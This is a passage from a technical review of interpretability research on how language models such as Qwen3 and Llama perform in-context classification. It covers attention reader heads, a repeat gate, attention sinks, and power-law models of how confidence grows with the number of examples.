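Their shortest prompts are laid out like the cooking prompt from the first section. Two sentences about cooking are labeled "foo", two reviews are labeled "bar", and the query, also about cooking, ends with an arrow.

Qwen3-4B has 36 layers, which Gao and Gao count from 0. It finds the answer in four steps:

1. At each label token, about twenty *writer heads* in layers 10 to 23 attend back to the preceding sentence and add its class to the token's residual stream. The first "foo" token then holds both its own identity and the class "cooking".
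2. At the final arrow, the model computes the class of the query, which is also cooking. Two heads in layers 22 and 23 do much of this work.
3. About ninety *reader heads* in the upper layers compare the query's class with the class stored at each label token. They attend more to the tokens that match, here the two "foo" tokens, and copy their labels to the final arrow.
4. *Copier heads* and MLPs in the last six layers turn the copied labels into label scores.

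The first step merges each input with its label. In the joined-token format, the two are already merged. *Revisiting In-Context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models* had already proposed a similar sequence, in which a model encodes each text and then merges it with its label.

For each task, the stored class takes up a single direction in the residual stream, so one number can describe it. Let $c_i$ be $+1$ if sentence $i$ is about cooking and $-1$ if it is a review, and define $c_q$ in the same way for the query. With $y_i = +1$ for "foo" and $-1$ for "bar", the linear reading becomes

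$$s = \beta\sum_i y_i\,c_i\,c_q .$$

In the example all four terms equal $\beta$, so the margin is $4\beta$.

A kernel vote has almost the same form here. If matching examples have weight $a$ and the others have weight $b$, the weight of example $i$ is $\frac{a+b}{2}+\frac{a-b}{2}c_ic_q$. When both labels are equally common, the constant term cancels, leaving the linear formula times a constant for any similarity function. Prompts with two clear classes therefore can't distinguish linear from exponential similarity, though they can still show whether examples compete for attention and whether their order matters.

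The lookup also requires the model to represent the relevant class. The models never learned tasks with classes such as word parity, however many examples they received. When Gao and Gao added a class direction to the right label tokens and the query by hand, accuracy on parity prompts rose from 50% to 71%. The later steps can evidently work even when the model does not represent the class on its own.

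### Testing each step with paired prompts

Most of the evidence comes from *twins*, pairs of prompts that match token for token except for one change, such as exchanging "foo" and "bar" throughout or replacing one cooking sentence with a review. The researchers copy an activation from one twin into the same position in the other and measure how much the margin changes.

Copying all keys and values at the label tokens from the exchanged prompt changes the margin by $-7.18$ nats in Qwen, exactly as much as exchanging the labels does. This is no evidence for the mechanism, because the same equality holds in any transformer, even an untrained one. Every other position has the same input in both prompts, so replacing everything it can receive from the label tokens must reproduce the result. Partial copies are more informative. The following effects are for the eight most selective reader heads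 in Qwen:

| Difference between the twins | Copied keys | Copied values |
|---|---|---|
| Labels exchanged | +0.56 | −2.16 |
| One sentence replaced by one from the other class | −0.55 | +0.10 |

The labels mostly act through the values and the classes through the keys, as both the linear and the kernel reading assume. But in these models too, a label has some influence on the attention weights. Copying the keys from the exchanged prompt raised the margin by 0.56 nats, and it would have changed nothing if labels affected only the values.

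A control for the second test replaced a sentence with another of the same class and length. This changed the margin by 0.08 nats, with a confidence interval that included zero. The readers therefore respond to the sentence's class rather than its details. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) recommends such controls because a head can be necessary for a task, and contain readable information about it, without performing the computation researchers attribute to that head.

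Other controls used random heads from the same layers and random directions of the same length. Whenever the researchers chose a set of heads on one sample of prompts, they tested it on another. Removing twenty readers lowered the margin by 0.74 nats on new prompts, while removing twenty random heads raised it by 0.02. (To remove a head, they replaced its output with its average over many prompts.)

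Replacing the query with a sentence of the other class changed the margin by $-1.33$ nats. Copying the outputs of the two query heads alone produced 40% of this effect, while random pairs of heads produced less than 4%. The direction these two heads write is nearly perpendicular to the one that stores the class at the label tokens. This is compatible with the linear reading because the matrix $M$ can match two different directions.

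### The softmax law

A reader's softmax includes every position in the prompt. Suppose there are $n$ labelled examples, of which $m$ match the query's class. Adding a constant to all attention scores leaves the softmax unchanged, so we can set the score of the non-matching label tokens to zero. Let each matching token have score $s$ and the attention sink have score $s_0$, and let $r$ be the sum of the exponentiated scores of all remaining positions. The softmax denominator is then

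$$m e^s + (n-m) + r + e^{s_0}.$$

Each matching token receives $e^s$ divided by this denominator. Adding up the $m$ matching tokens gives their total attention weight:

$$A = \frac{m e^s}{m e^s + (n-m) + C}, \qquad C = r+e^{s_0}.$$

The two parts of $C$ appear only as a sum, so measurements of $A$ cannot separate them.

The algebra is trivial, as Gao and Gao say themselves. Their empirical claim is that $s$ and $C$ stay the same for each head when the prompt changes. They fitted the constants on prompts with twelve examples divided among two, three, four or six classes, then used them to predict two other kinds of prompt:

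| Prompts | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve examples (fitted) | 127 of 140 heads within 0.1 | 124 of 125 heads within 0.1 |
| One example per class (predicted) | Median error 0.07 | Median error 0.04 |
| Eighteen examples (predicted) | Median error 0.15 | Median error 0.13 |

The fit on twelve examples is weaker evidence than the counts suggest. Two constants were fitted to only four conditions, and many heads put just a few hundredths of their attention on the matching tokens, so an error below 0.1 is easy to achieve. The prediction for one example per class is stronger evidence, particularly for the most selective reader heads, which matched it closely.

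The prediction for eighteen examples failed because both models' median errors were well above the limit of 0.07 that the researchers had set. The law overestimated the attention to matching tokens in more than 90% of heads.

The fitted prompts show a hint of this problem. Under the law, the ratio $A/(1-A)$ must at least triple when the number of matching examples rises from two to six. The most selective readers put about 0.45 of their attention on matching tokens with two examples, so they should put at least 0.71 there with six. They put between 0.6 and 0.8, so some already fell short.

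Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, found a similar competition for attention in models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, including Llama-3.2-3B. The models had to recall a code from a long text. On one of the models, 32,000 tokens of neutral filler barely affected accuracy, but sentences in the same format as the evidence reduced it to between 11% and 21%. Most of the drop came from sentences that gave the same item a different code. Attention to the correct sentence explained 35% to 58% of the variance in the loss, while text length explained at most 8%. These are correlations, since Liu did not intervene on the attention.

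### A nearly fixed share for the matching examples

The law failed because a head's attention to the matching tokens hardly grew with their number. Head 11 of layer 29 in Qwen put 0.18 of its attention on them when there were six and 0.19 when there were nine. With its constants set to give 0.18 for six matching examples out of twelve, the law predicts between 0.23 and 0.25 for nine out of eighteen. The average weight per matching example fell from 0.030 to 0.021.

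This result contradicts a sum that is not divided by $n$, but it is compatible with an average, because half the examples match the query in both prompts. The linear reading can therefore explain the result if $M$ is proportional to $1/n$. Individual heads also do not determine how the whole model's margin grows with more examples, because later layers can amplify what the readers copy.

The sink had a fixed score in the earlier worked example, but here its share of the attention is nearly fixed instead. However many matching examples there were, that share stayed between 0.34 and 0.36 in Qwen's most selective readers and between 0.42 and 0.45 in Llama's.

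Longer prompts also contain more words and arrows, but the law leaves out this growth by keeping $r$ constant. The extra words and arrows could explain why the matching tokens do not gain attention, but not why the sink keeps its share. If every other part of the denominator grew by half and the sink's score stayed fixed, its share would fall from 0.35 to 0.26. The sink's score must therefore rise by about 0.4 relative to the others. Gao and Gao have no explanation for this rise.

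Results from other models show that the sink's share of attention depends on architecture and training. *SMELT* (2026) studied a transformer that passes its input through the same layers twice. On a bracket-matching task, the share of one head's attention on the first token fell from 0.60 on the first pass to 0.02 on the second, while the share on the example answers rose from 0.24 to 0.85. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) found that far fewer heads develop sinks if training leaves out short contexts.

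Among the label tokens, many readers are probably close to their linear range. Gao and Gao report that a single reader's scores are only 0.2 to 0.4 higher for matching tokens. With a difference of 0.4 and equally common classes, the matching tokens receive 59.9% of the attention that goes to labels, and the first-order expansion gives 60.0%. The most selective readers have larger differences. But the division of attention between the labels and the sink is far from linear and can change drastically from one prompt to another.

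### The repeat gate

With one example per class, the models retrieved the right label about 20% of the time. With two per class, accuracy was 60% to 80%, and with six it was 96%. A plain sum should give the right answer with one clear example of each class, although its margin also shrinks when there are fewer examples.

The obstacle is that no label repeats. A label that appears only once can still be retrieved if other labels in the prompt repeat, so the condition applies to the prompt as a whole. Gao and Gao traced it to a signal that acts as a gate:

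- Sixteen heads in layers 1 to 9 attend from each label token to earlier copies of the same token.
- Heads in layers 20 to 23 average the resulting signal over the label tokens and add it to the residual stream at the final arrow.
- There the signal lowers the readers' attention score for the sink, which leaves more attention for the labels.

When no label repeats, head 11 of layer 29 puts 0.91 of its attention on the sink, compared with 0.21 when labels do repeat.

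The paired prompts for this test differ in more than repetition. In the cooking prompt, the version without repeats could use "foo", "bar", "vex" and "baz". Each label would have one supporting example instead of two, and cooking sentences would have two different labels. With these changes, a plain sum would also give a less certain prediction of "foo".

Steering the model is a cleaner test because it leaves the prompt unchanged. On prompts without repeats, Gao and Gao added the gate direction to the residual stream at the strength the model itself uses. In three readers, the sink's score fell by 1.75 to 3.65 relative to the matching tokens, while a random direction changed it by at most 0.2. In a further experiment, adding the direction after removing the sixteen repeat detectors raised the margin by 0.58 nats. Removing the direction from the queries of twenty readers reversed about a quarter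 of this gain. Much of the effect must therefore come through other routes, which Gao and Gao could not identify.

The gate contradicts the linear reading more directly than the fixed share of attention does. It makes each example's effect depend on whether two labels elsewhere in the prompt match, which no fixed $M$ can express. Deleting the second "foo" and the second "bar" from the cooking prompt would halve a plain sum, but it would also close the gate because no label would be repeated. An additive formula could still describe the retrieval once a gate is open.

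A sink is useful here because softmax weights must sum to one, so a head can contribute nothing only by attending to a token whose value is close to zero. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that a sink is necessary for a simple task in which the model must output the average of the previous tokens after a trigger, and zero otherwise. To solve it almost perfectly, a single softmax layer must put nearly all its attention on the first token wherever there is no trigger. A layer that sets negative scores to zero and does not normalise the weights can solve the task without a sink.

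Whether a gate develops depends on the training data. Gao and Gao trained small transformers with 3.4 million parameters on a synthetic version of the task. No gate appeared when the examples always determined the query's label. They then made the correct label unpredictable in prompts without repeats, so that retrieval helped only when a label repeated. A gate appeared in all four training runs that learned the task. Laboratory tasks usually resemble the first case because their examples are always informative, so they would not be expected to produce a gate. Ordinary text, however, often has arrows and isolated labels that follow no rule.

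The gate also varies between pretrained models. When each of four labels appeared once, Qwen output one of them on 10% of prompts, and Llama did so on 67%.

### Heads that suppress the latest label

In Qwen, 24 heads in layers 22 to 34, which Gao and Gao call *brakes*, lower the score of the most recent label. Removing all 24 raised the margin by 1.39 nats on new prompts, from an average of about 0.7, while removing 24 random heads raised it by 0.22. The equivalent group in Llama had an effect of 1.90 nats, although removing any single Llama head changed the margin by at most 0.12.

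The brakes counteract the readers' bias toward later labels. The readers' attention scores rise by 0.5 to 0.85 from the first label token to the last, so the last token gets 1.6 to 2.3 times as much attention as the first, other things being equal. Without the brakes, the model is biased toward whichever label came last. The brakes therefore help explain why shuffling the examples leaves the average margin unchanged.

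The brakes must do more than correct for order. If the last label is right about half the time, a pure correction would help on some prompts and hurt on others, so removing it would barely change the average. The large increase suggests that the brakes also weaken the label that the readers are copying. They resemble heads that other researchers have found to suppress repeated words. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) studied such heads in models of 160 million to 1 billion parameters and found that the models learn to copy before they learn to suppress a repeated name.

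The plain linear reading has no term for either effect. A formula with position weights could represent the readers' bias towards later examples, but it would also need negative terms to represent the brakes.

### Does the margin add up?

The contributions of the heads and MLPs add up to the model's own margin, as the first section noted, to within about 0.05 nats. Gao and Gao used this sum to find which components write the answer. The main contributions in Qwen, in nats, were:

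| Component | Margin on the original prompt | Change when the query's class changes |
|---|---|---|
| Attention in layers 21 to 29 | +0.14 | −0.36 |
| Attention in layers 30 to 35 | +0.66 | −1.12 |
| Late MLPs | −0.11 | +0.25 |
| Whole model | +0.68 | −1.33 |

No head contributed more than 0.2 nats. Fourteen heads accounted for half of the change in the last column, and 46 accounted for 80%.

These many small contributions are consistent with the linear interpretation, but they are weak evidence for it because they are summed over components rather than examples.

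The contributions also do not predict what happens when heads are removed. The researchers expected from the decomposition that removing the seven largest contributors in the copier layers would lower the margin by 0.3 to 0.5 nats. The measured drop was 0.16 nats, with a confidence interval that included zero. Doubling the output of three readers raised the margin, as expected if the margin is a sum of contributions, but even a fourfold increase did not compensate for removing seventeen others.

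To test whether the heads they had named were sufficient, they kept 79 of them active at the final arrow and replaced the output of every other head there with one from a different prompt. With rare words as labels, 59% of the margin remained, and with symbols like "foo", 49%. When they instead kept about as many random heads active, most or all of the margin disappeared. These results support their account of how the model reads the stored labels. The experiment does not test how the model stores them, because they left the label tokens intact.

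#### Do examples contribute separately?

Two studies of other tasks tested additivity over examples more directly. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* examined tasks such as naming a country's capital in six models, including Llama-3.2-3B. A few attention heads at the end of the prompt produce a *function vector*, which makes the model perform the task even when inserted into a prompt without examples. The researchers computed a separate vector for each example by blocking attention to the others, then fitted one weight per example position across many prompts. In their main model, Gemma-2-2B, the weighted sum explained at least 87.5% of the variance in the full vector on average.

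Part of this success comes from what all prompts for a task have in common. Even when the researchers used example vectors from the wrong prompts, the sum often explained 70% to 80% of the variance. Still, inserting the reconstructed vector recovered most of the full vector's effect on accuracy, so the additive description captures something the model uses.

Unlike in the linear reading, the sum's weights do not depend on how similar each example is to the query. The models already encode the capitals, so the examples only have to identify the task. Attention heads therefore give more weight to examples that rule out other tasks. In one set of verb prompts, most examples had identical present and past forms, like "let". The share of attention on the few verbs whose forms differed rose from 32% to 61% when the examples could attend to one another.

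Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025), in *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, found that interactions between examples can be essential. When they made Gemma-2-2B process each example separately before combining them, it kept at least 85% of its accuracy on three tasks, but less than 60% on capitalising words and naming capital cities. Letting examples receive information from earlier ones restored at least 90% of the model's accuracy on every task. An approximation with a separate term for each example therefore works well on some tasks but poorly on others.

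Models also depart from a plain sum when examples conflict. Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, gave Qwen3 and Llama-3 models up to eight examples of a rule and corrupted one. Accuracy fell by 16 percentage points on average and by as much as 58. When the corrupted example turned a right answer into a wrong one on an arithmetic task, Llama-3.2-3B's answer followed the corrupted rule 71% of the time. If all eight examples had equal weight, the seven correct ones would outweigh the corrupted one. The linear reading allows unequal weights only if they come from similarity to the query, but here the damage also depended on the position of the corrupted example.

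### Word labels and model size

When the labels are meaningful words, part of the margin comes from their meaning rather than from the examples. Gao and Gao labelled sentences about animals "animal" and sentences about food "food", then swapped the two labels. Qwen3-4B's margin was 5.40 nats with the natural labels and 0.35 with the swapped ones. Half the sum, about 2.9 nats, comes from the examples, and half the difference, about 2.5 nats, comes from the meaning of the words. A linear formula for such prompts needs a separate term for meaning, which the main retrieval heads do not supply.

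Within the Qwen3 family, both parts grow with model size, but the part that follows the examples grows faster:

| Parameters | Follows the examples | Follows word meaning | Margin with exchanged labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 1.07 | 1.10 | −0.03 |
| 1.7 billion | 1.72 | 1.58 | +0.14 |
| 4 billion | 2.87 | 2.52 | +0.35 |
| 8 billion | 3.90 | 2.85 | +1.05 |

All four sizes had readers, brakes and a working gate. The three model families differed more in how the copied information reached the label scores. In Qwen and SmolLM3, late attention heads and MLPs relayed much of what the readers copied, while Llama's readers acted on the scores directly.

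Most of these tests involved two classes, short sentences and at most twelve examples. The only longer prompts on which Gao and Gao measured the readers' attention had eighteen examples, and the softmax law failed on them. They did not study models with more than 8 billion parameters, long-form tasks or retrieval among many classes.

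## How a language model's confidence grows with the number of examples

Gao and Gao's prompts had at most eighteen examples, too few to show whether a model's confidence keeps growing as the prompt gets longer. If a model summed over the $n$ examples without dividing by $n$, its margin would grow in proportion to $n$, whereas with an average or a softmax vote it would level off. The log-odds of language models tested with up to 128 examples keep rising, but more and more slowly, which seems to put them between these two predictions.

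### Why evidence adds up

Suppose a reasoner has to choose between two hypotheses, $c$ and $c'$. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by a factor for each example: its probability under $c$ divided by its probability under $c'$. If the examples are independent under each hypothesis, taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

$$\log\frac{p(c\mid x_1,\dots,x_n)}{p(c'\mid x_1,\dots,x_n)} = \log\frac{p(c)}{p(c')} + \sum_{i=1}^n \log\frac{p(x_i\mid c)}{p(x_i\mid c')}.$$

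If the prior odds of $c$ are 1 to 1,000 and each example is twice as probable under $c$ as under the alternative, ten examples bring the odds to about even, because $2^{10}$ is 1,024. The probability of $c$ is 3% after five examples, 51% after ten and 97% after fifteen. The log-odds rise linearly while the probability follows a sigmoid curve, so accuracy can jump suddenly without a sudden change in the computation.

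The Bayesian sum resembles the linear reading, but its terms measure how well each example fits a hypothesis rather than how similar the example is to the query. A Bayesian reasoner's margin between labels can level off while its belief in the hypothesis keeps growing. If the hypothesis predicts the right label only 95% of the time, the margin can never exceed $\log(0.95/0.05)$, or about 2.9 nats. A margin that levels off therefore does not prove that the model is averaging over the examples.

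### A power law for log-odds

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) measures this growth mainly in Llama-3.1-8B, and also in Qwen-2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-70B. Each of the five main datasets describes a persona, such as a narcissist or someone who believes that life has no meaning. Each example is a question about whether the model would say a certain statement, followed by the persona's answer, "Yes" or "No". Each answer is right for half the statements, so a general preference for one word would not help.

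They used 25 prompt lengths between 0 and 128 examples, and averaged the probability of the persona's answer over 100 random prompts at each length. They then fitted

$$\log\frac{p(c\mid x)}{p(c'\mid x)} = b+\gamma\,n^{1-\alpha},$$

where $c$ is the persona, $c'$ is any other behaviour, $b$ is the prior log-odds and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the evidence. With $\alpha = 0$ the log-odds grow linearly, as for the ideal reasoner. With $\alpha = 0.5$ they grow as $\sqrt n$, so the hundredth example adds about half as much as the twenty-fifth. There is no single value of $\alpha$, since Bigelow and colleagues fitted it separately for each model and dataset, but they describe the growth as slower than linear throughout.

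The law gives the number of examples needed to reach even odds:

$$n^* = \left(\frac{-b}{\gamma}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

With $b=-5$ and $\gamma=0.5$, this is 10 examples for $\alpha=0$ and 100 for $\alpha=0.5$. The probability of the persona's answer is then:

| Examples | $\alpha=0$ | $\alpha=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 5 | 7.6% | 2.0% |
| 10 | 50% | 3.2% |
| 20 | 99.3% | 5.9% |
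| 100 | over 99.9% | 50% |
| 400 | over 99.9% | 99.3% |

A linear reading could reproduce the case $\alpha = 0.5$ only if $M$ shrank as $1/\sqrt n$. A fixed $M$ would make the margin grow too fast, and an $M$ proportional to $1/n$ would stop it from growing.

#### Where the exponent comes from

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) introduced the discount to model how a network's preference between two strategies changes during training. Bigelow and colleagues apply it to examples in a prompt. They assume that the model's loss on the $n$-th example exceeds its eventual minimum by $A/n^\alpha$. These excess losses over the first $n$ examples add up to about $\frac{A}{1-\alpha}n^{1-\alpha}$, which they take as the evidence.

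This step is questionable because an ideal reasoner stops making errors once it is convinced, so its total loss stays bounded while its evidence keeps growing. In the example with prior odds of 1 to 1,000, the total loss could not exceed 6.9 nats if the right hypothesis predicted every answer with certainty. The power law is therefore better seen as an empirical fit than as a consequence of Bayesian reasoning.

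#### Steering as a change of prior

*Activation steering* adds a fixed vector to a model's internal activations. Bigelow and colleagues averaged the difference between activations for the persona's answers and for the opposite answers, multiplied the result by a strength $m$, and added it at one layer. If belief in the persona corresponds to a direction in the residual stream, steering should add the same amount, $am$, to the log-odds at every prompt length, as a different prior would.

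In the numerical example, steering that adds 2.5 nats would halve the initial deficit. The model would then reach even odds after 5 examples instead of 10 with $\alpha=0$, and after 25 instead of 100 with $\alpha=0.5$.

The complete law, with four fitted constants, closely matched the 725 averages for each model and dataset. On held-out data, its predictions correlated at 0.98 with Llama-3.1-8B's probabilities. The correlation between predicted and observed even-odds points was 0.97 for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma and 0.91 for Qwen. The law also worked in a sentiment task with switched labels, a task closer to the labelled prompts of the previous section.

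These figures are a stricter test of steering than of growth with $n$. The held-out data came from steering strengths left out of the fit, but the fit included every prompt length at other strengths, so it did not have to predict results for longer prompts from shorter ones. Many of the probabilities were also close to 1, where very different log-odds give nearly the same probability.

Additivity holds only within limits. Strong steering pushed the answers towards chance even in long prompts, and steering had no clear effect on another model, phi-4-mini-instruct. Where additivity holds, the constant shift suggests that steering changes the prior rather than acting like a fixed number of extra examples, because under a power law extra examples would matter less as the prompt grew. But the two explanations are hardest to tell apart in long prompts, where the persona's answer is already almost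 certain.

### Learning a graph from a walk

Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, fitted the same law to a task with no labels. They arranged 16 words in a four-by-four grid or a ring, and generated text by walking at random between neighbouring words. Llama-3.1-8B had to continue the walk, and its prediction was correct if it was a neighbour of the current word. In this version of the law, $n$ is the number of words in the walk, and the sigmoid runs from a starting accuracy to a final accuracy instead of from 0 to 1.

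Kowalyshyn and colleagues also mixed walks from both graphs, the grid and the ring. Separate growth constants for the two graphs fitted better than a shared curve in which only the prior differed, and the grid had the lower prior. They interpret the lower prior as a penalty on complexity, because describing the grid takes 96 bits and describing the ring takes 64. With only two graphs, though, any difference between the priors can be expressed as such a penalty. In one condition, the fitted baseline also hit the limit of its allowed range.

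Their causal interventions used prompts of 1,400 tokens. They copied the residual stream at the last word of a grid prompt into a ring prompt that ended with the same word, and measured how far the model's preference moved from ring neighbours to grid neighbours. Copying after layer 16 moved the preference by 60% of the full difference, compared with 86% after layer 26 and 99% after layer 30. The layer 16 result is more informative than the layer 30 result, which is nearly guaranteed because hardly any computation remains after layer 30 of this 32-layer model.

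Steering used the average difference between grid and ring activations, computed on separate prompts. At strengths of 1, 2 and 5, it produced 9%, 18% and 45% of the full difference. This nearly proportional response fits an additive account, although steering in the opposite direction at strength 5 produced only 19%. A random vector of the same length and a vector computed after shuffling the graph labels had almost no effect.

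The interventions show that information about the type of graph influences the predictions. They do not test the growth law, because every prompt had the same length. The results are also consistent with a simpler mechanism, in which attention heads copy whatever followed the current word earlier in the walk. Kowalyshyn and colleagues conclude that the model probably uses both graph information and copying.

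### When the evidence is known exactly

In natural prompts, nobody knows how much evidence an example contains. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, controlled the amount of evidence by using arithmetic on the numbers 0 to 16, where results wrap around after 16. The hidden task was addition, subtraction or multiplication, and each example showed two inputs and a result that was correct 95% of the time. Some examples used inputs that give different results under the three tasks. Others always used $(0,0)$, which gives 0 under all three and so reveals nothing about the task.

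An informative example adds an average of 5.41 nats of evidence for the true task over either alternative. If a quarter of the examples are informative, the average across all examples is 1.35 nats. In simulations, the evidence computed by exact Bayesian inference grew linearly at almost exactly this rate. Evidence must grow this way when examples are independent, so the result confirms the set-up but is not evidence about transformers.

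The researchers also trained five two-layer transformers to identify the task. Converting the average errors into log-odds for the true task makes the comparison easier. With a quarter of the examples informative:

| Examples | Average evidence (nats) | Exact Bayesian calculation | Trained transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | −0.0 | −0.7 |
| 4 | 5.4 | 1.3 | −0.2 |
| 16 | 21.7 | 4.4 | 0.9 |
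| 64 | 86.6 | 18.3 | 3.0 |

Although its evidence grows linearly, even the exact calculation appears to gain confidence more slowly than linearly over the first 16 examples because the results are averaged over prompts. About 1% of prompts with 16 examples contain no informative example, and these prompts account for about half of the average error. Bigelow and colleagues also fitted averages over prompts, and note that their law describes averages better than individual results. Part of their $\alpha$ could come from differences between prompts.

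Averaging is only part of the explanation, because the transformers had a much higher error than the exact calculation on the same task. When every example was informative, their error after eight examples was 6.3%, while the exact calculation's was below one in a trillion. Their log-odds, measured from the starting value, grew roughly as $n^{0.7}$ between 1 and 16 examples and barely rose from 32 to 64. The result shows that a trained transformer can accumulate linear evidence slowly, but these networks were small, so it does not show that large language models do so for the same reason.

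The number of examples matters less than which possible rules they exclude. Tong and colleagues asked Qwen3-235B to name the sport associated with a country. Accuracy rose from 42% with two examples to 60% with eight when the examples pointed to a single rule, but fell from 27% to 20% when they fitted several rules.

### What the curve leaves open

A good fit to the power law does not even establish that the log-odds grow without limit. Suppose each example has a weight of 1 and the rest of the prompt has a fixed weight of 11.3, so that the examples' share of the total is $n/(n+11.3)$. If the log-odds depend on this share, they eventually settle, but the probabilities can stay close to those of a power law:

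| Examples | Power law, $-5+1.5\sqrt n$ | Settling share, $-5+10.2\,n/(n+11.3)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12% | 9% |
| 8 | 32% | 32% |
| 16 | 73% | 73% |
| 32 | 97% | 93% |
| 128 | over 99.9% | 99% |

At 128 examples the log-odds are 12.0 and 4.4, which differ greatly even though the corresponding probabilities are almost the same. To measure how confidence grows, researchers should therefore compute the margin for each prompt and then average the margins, instead of averaging the probabilities first.

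Even if those margins grew as a power of $n$, several mechanisms could be responsible. The examples might split a nearly fixed share of attention, as in the reader heads of the previous section, while later layers partly compensate for each example's smaller portion.

The examples might also be redundant. A hundred statements that express the same trait probably overlap substantially, so an ideal reasoner should count them as fewer than a hundred. If the noise in any two pieces of evidence has a correlation of 0.1, a hundred pieces are worth about nine independent ones. Tong and colleagues found a slight effect of this kind in small transformers trained on prompts with repeated instructions. The models responded to the number of *distinct* instructions and not detectably to the number of copies. The effect was only about 0.02 nats for 64 distinct instructions, although each one carried about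 1.3 nats of evidence.

Finally, the model might discount later examples even when they are independent. But language models can also overreact to evidence. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) gave models up to 16 experimental results and asked after each one how probable a biological hypothesis was. They measured the *weight of evidence*, the change in log-odds that each result produced, and found that these changes tended to be larger than the outcomes justified. The models stated these probabilities in words, so the finding may not carry over to label scores. The measure would be useful for labelled examples, because it records what each example adds at its position in the prompt.

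With that measure, two changes to a long prompt could help separate the explanations:

| Change | Shared attention | Redundant examples | Discounting of later examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace similar examples with more varied ones | Little effect on growth | Growth becomes closer to linear | Little effect on growth |
| Reverse the label of one example | Similar effect at any position | Strong effect at any position | Weaker effect near the end |
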